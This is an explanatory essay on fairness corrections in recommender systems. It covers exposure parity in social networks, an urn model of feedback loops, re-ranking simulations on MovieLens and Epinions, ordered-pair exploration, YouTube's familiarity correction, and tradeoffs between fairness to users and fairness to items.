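Exposure parity worked as designed, cutting the majority's share of exposure from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its 65% share of members. The gap in connections still grew, though more slowly, and minority members ended with an average of only 2.1 more connections than they would have had without the correction. Utility parity added 2.6 connections, and the gap grew under it too.

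One reason is that majority members were more likely to connect when the system recommended them. Utility parity largely solved this problem. Under it, 65.4% of the people who gained a connection by appearing on another member's list were majority members, almost exactly the majority's share of the population. But every connection also benefits the person who received the list, and well-connected members received lists more often and connected with more of the people on them. At the starting network sizes, a majority member got a list about every 600 steps and a minority member about every 660. When the researchers counted both people in each new connection, 68.7% were majority members.

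This gap exists between heavy and light users as well as between groups. A rule that only controls who appears on the lists cannot remove the advantage of people who use the lists more.

### The urn model

To explain the result, Akpinar and colleagues used a simpler model related to Pólya's urn. In the classic version, an urn starts with coloured balls, such as two red and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random and returns it along with another of the same colour.

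| Draw | Balls in the urn afterwards | Chance that the next ball is red |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 red, 1 blue | 67% |
| Red | 3 red, 1 blue | 75% |
| Red | 4 red, 1 blue | 80% |
| Blue | 4 red, 2 blue | 67% |

Early draws matter most, because one extra ball changes a small urn much more than a large one. Luck can produce a lasting gap, but in the classic urn the chance of drawing red stays the same on average. After the first draw, the chance of red is 75% two thirds of the time and 50% one third of the time, which averages to the original 67%.

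Akpinar and colleagues added two groups of people who prefer to connect within their own group. Each person now has one ball per connection. At each step, a newcomer joins, and the system draws a ball and suggests its owner. The two connect with a probability of, say, 0.7 if they belong to the same group and 0.3 otherwise. If they don't connect, the system draws again. Each new connection adds one ball for each of them.

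Suppose the minority has 35% of the members and 35% of the balls, so both groups have equally large networks. The chance that a majority newcomer connects with a minority member is

(0.35 × 0.3) / (0.35 × 0.3 + 0.65 × 0.7) = 19%

A minority newcomer has a 56% chance of connecting with a minority member. Since 65% of newcomers belong to the majority, about 32% of all newcomers connect with a minority member. Newcomers are 35% minority, so the minority gets about 33% of the new balls. Its share of the urn falls, so the system draws its members less often and the share falls further. It eventually settles at about 32%. Majority members then have 13% more connections on average.

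Under exposure parity, the system first chooses a group according to its share of the population, then draws a ball from that group. A group's exposure no longer falls when its share of the balls does, which breaks the feedback loop. But people still prefer their own group, and the majority has more people, so the minority's share settles at about 33% and majority members keep a lead of about 8%.

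The gap stops growing in this model because the chance of connecting never changes. In the full simulation, that chance rises with the size of a member's network, which may be why the gap kept widening there.

Akpinar and colleagues prove that a correction can produce equal networks if it changes with the current state of the system. It has to discard some suggestions so that 35% of newcomers always connect with a minority member. In the example, the system would have to be 2.3 times as likely to keep a minority suggestion as a majority one for majority newcomers, and do the reverse for minority newcomers. It would therefore have to work against the preferences of both groups.

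### Re-ranking with lasting effects

Holzleitner and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion about re-ranking. They simulated 50 rounds with eight algorithms and a list of the most popular items, using two MovieLens datasets, Amazon music ratings and Epinions. In each round, the system retrained its models and recommended 30 items to each user. Each user then picked one of the 30 at random and rated it about 4.

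Without a correction, the recommended items became popular much faster than they would have under random recommendations, which would add about two ratings per film per round on MovieLens 1M and one per item on Epinions. Most algorithms also spread their recommendations less evenly over time.

On MovieLens 1M, xQuAD and calibration kept recommendations less popular than uncorrected ones for all 50 rounds, most clearly for BPR and EASE^R, a linear model. But the corrections had a noticeable effect only with weights of 0.6 or 0.8. xQuAD was often better than calibration at getting tail items onto lists. On Epinions, both could have little effect even with high weights. With BPR, the gap between the true positive rates of head and tail items could even widen.

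Part of the difference between the datasets may come from how much of their data was simulated. By the end, the MovieLens log contained about 0.5 simulated ratings for every real one and the Epinions log contained 1.4, so the feedback loop had more influence on Epinions.

The effects were "lasting" in the sense that re-ranking kept working while the platform applied it in every round. The simulation did not test what would happen if the platform stopped. The benefit would continue for a while if the new ratings had taught the model to recommend more tail items; otherwise, the gap would return at the next update. Akpinar and colleagues cite some evidence that models can learn this, a 2021 simulation by Ferraro, Serra and Bauer in which repeated re-ranking for gender balance in music led the algorithm to make fairer recommendations by itself.

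### Why the two simulations disagree

| | Akpinar and colleagues | Holzleitner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Majority and minority members | Head and tail items |
| User's response | Depends on network size, shared connections and similarity | Random pick from the list |
| Frequency of use | Higher for well-connected members | One pick per user per round |
| Main outcome | Number of connections | Popularity and variety of recommended items |

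The random picks favour re-ranking because tail items given 35% of the places also get 35% of the new ratings. If people were twice as likely to choose a head item as a tail item, the tail would get only 21%, and the next model would train on more uneven data. The second case is closer to what happened in the social network, where equal exposure did not lead to equal connections.

The studies also used different measures of success. Akpinar and colleagues' correction kept exposure almost equal, but it failed because the connections that followed were unequal. Holzleitner and colleagues mostly measured what appeared on the lists. They also picked items at random from each list, so tail items had the same chance of being chosen as head items, and unequal responses could not undo the correction.

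The simulation by Holzleitner and colleagues also has every user add one rating per round, although heavy users on a real platform would probably keep adding more than light users. After 50 rounds, a user who started with 10 ratings has 60 and one who started with 500 has 550, so the heavy user goes from having 50 times as many ratings to about 9 times as many.

The two results are therefore compatible. Re-ranking can keep tail items on people's lists through many updates, but whether those items gain an audience depends on how people respond to them. Neither simulation shows how people would respond on a real platform.

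### Starting before the gap opens

A platform can reserve some recommendations for finding out which items are good, instead of correcting a model's lists. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, propose doing this systematically rather than at random. In their model, all users agree on which creators are best. The platform recommends one creator to each user per round, and the user follows that creator only if the creator is better than everyone the user already follows.

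In the first two rounds, the platform shows each ordered pair of creators to the same number of users. With three creators, A (the best), B and C, six users would see AB, BA, AC, CA, BC and CB. All four users who see A follow A. B gains three followers, because the user who saw A first doesn't follow B. C gains two, from the users who saw C first. The creators' follower counts are now in order of quality, and the platform can switch to any other recommendation method.

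Jaoua and colleagues call a result fair to the third-best creator, for example, if that creator ranks third or higher by followers. With 100 creators and 49,500 users, each creator got a fair result in at least 80% of simulations that began with ordered pairs. Without ordered pairs at the start, the worst-treated creator got a fair result in 57% of simulations with popularity-based recommendations and 58% with random ones. Starting with ordered pairs did not make users less satisfied.

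The method worked less well when the platform already had ratings. Jaoua and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100 film-noir titles, using the earliest MovieLens ratings as the starting point and IMDb rankings as a measure of quality. With less than 5% of the ratings, ordered pairs still gave the fairest results, and more than 70% of outcomes were fair. At 5.3%, they did no better than the other methods. With more ratings, the share of fair outcomes fell to about 40%, and popularity-based recommendations did better.

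Later correction fails because users in the model never follow anyone worse than their current favourite. If everybody follows the best and third-best creators, nobody will ever follow the second-best one, whatever the platform recommends. Real people follow many creators and sometimes lose interest in them, so the 5% cut-off probably has little bearing on actual platforms. It is more plausible that gaps are generally easier to prevent than to reverse, since the mix in the urn also becomes harder to change as the urn fills up.

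The method needs many users. With 10,000 creators, there are nearly 100 million ordered pairs, and each requires at least one user. If users judge quality correctly only 90% of the time, a reliable comparison requires 22 users per pair under the paper's formula. As a more practical use, Jaoua and colleagues suggest that established platforms could show ordered pairs only to new users and compare their choices with the existing ranking.

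### YouTube's correction for familiarity

YouTube has deployed a correction that targets a slightly different problem. People tend to give higher ratings to what they already know, so a model trained on those ratings favours familiar channels. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*, correct the model's prediction of how satisfied a viewer will be:

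corrected score = predicted score / average predicted score at the same level of familiarity

Familiarity includes how often and how recently the viewer watched similar content. Suppose videos from channels the viewer often watches have an average predicted score of 0.8, and those from unfamiliar channels have an average of 0.5. Dividing each score by its group's average turns a familiar video's 0.84 into 1.05 and an unfamiliar video's 0.6 into 1.2, so the unfamiliar video now has the higher score. YouTube feeds the adjusted score into the rest of its ranking system, which it leaves unchanged. For simple measures of familiarity, YouTube sorts videos into groups and calculates each group's average. For more detailed measures, a small neural network estimates the average.

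The correction adapts as viewing habits change because YouTube keeps estimating the averages from new data, which avoids the main weakness of a fixed α. But people also watch familiar channels because they like them, so dividing by the average removes some of that real preference along with the bias.

Ren and colleagues compared their method with four others in live tests:

| Correction | Exposure of emerging creators | Share of watch time on content new to the viewer | Overall watch time |
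|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity correction | +0.03% | +0.83 points | +0.05% |
| Re-ranking focused on items | +0.02% | +0.18 points | +0.02% |
| Re-ranking focused on users | +0.01% | +0.10 points | 0.00% |
| Penalty for overall popularity | +0.01% | +0.31 points | +0.02% |
| Weakening popularity signals inside the model | −0.02% | +0.86 points | +0.03% |

The familiarity correction kept overall watch time stable while moving viewing towards unfamiliar content. The measured benefit to emerging creators was tiny, about three extra views for every 10,000. The correction's published confidence intervals cannot be right. For example, the interval for the 0.83-point increase runs from −0.08 to +0.10, which does not include 0.83. The intervals for the four other methods all include zero for emerging creators, so the tests do not show that any of the five methods helped these creators.

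This suggests that recommending unfamiliar content differs from recommending unpopular content. A viewer who has never watched a famous comedian may get that comedian's videos instead of another clip from a favourite channel. The correction may therefore do more to widen each person's viewing than to narrow the gap between popular and unpopular creators. Ren and colleagues report short-term engagement, so we cannot tell from the tests whether the small gain for emerging creators would build up over later updates.

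### Who pays for the correction?

Promoting tail items can leave users no worse off if their tastes differ enough. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) illustrates this with an example in which half the users value item A at 0.9 and item B at 0.1, and the other half the reverse. Recommending each user's favourite is best for users and also treats the two items equally.

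If all users prefer A, treating both items equally means showing B half the time. This cuts each user's average value from 0.9 to 0.5, a loss of 44%. Greenwood and colleagues tested this idea with a prototype that recommended scientific preprints, and found that users lost more value from fairness to items when their interests were similar.

They also prove that, in the worst case, a system that tries to be fair to items will give the least popular ones to the users it knows least about. This can happen even if the system also tries to protect the worst-off user. A likely reason is that the system has to show unpopular items to somebody, and the loss in recommendation quality looks smallest for a user whose preferences it cannot distinguish, though that user may have strong preferences it has not yet learned. In the preprint data, users with little history did get poor recommendations, but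 fairness to items did not make this worse on average. The experiment covered a single round, so it does not show whether these users would leave or whether the system would learn their tastes.

Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, looked for the point at which more variety stops helping a user. They used MovieLens and Last.fm data and four recommenders, grouped each user's recommendation lists by the variety of content types in them, and measured how often the user's next choice appeared on the list. A user reached saturation at the first level of variety that brought no improvement over the level below. Users with short histories tended to reach it earlier.

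This result fits the worry that pushing novelty is hardest on light users, but the method may exaggerate the effect. The study counts a user as saturated if the system fails to predict their next choice at both of the lowest levels of variety, because the improvement between them is then zero. This is more likely for someone with few recorded choices. The study also compared lists that happened to vary, without applying a fairness correction or testing how users reacted to the lists. At YouTube, new and light users increased their share of viewing on unfamiliar content more than others did, which suggests that many of them accept it. But Ren and colleagues do not report watch time separately for those users.

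A correction for items can therefore widen the gap between users, as it did slightly when Naghiaei and colleagues re-ranked lists to help tail items. A platform could avoid this by applying weaker corrections to light users, as Ayiku and colleagues suggest, but most of the tail's extra exposure would then have to come from heavy users' lists. If heavy users are 5% of users and everyone sees the same number of lists, raising the tail's share of heavy users' lists from 10% to 50% would raise its overall share by only 2 percentage points. If heavy users see ten times as many lists as light users, the increase would be about 14 points. How well a platform can protect light users while still helping tail items therefore depends largely on heavy users' share of all exposure.
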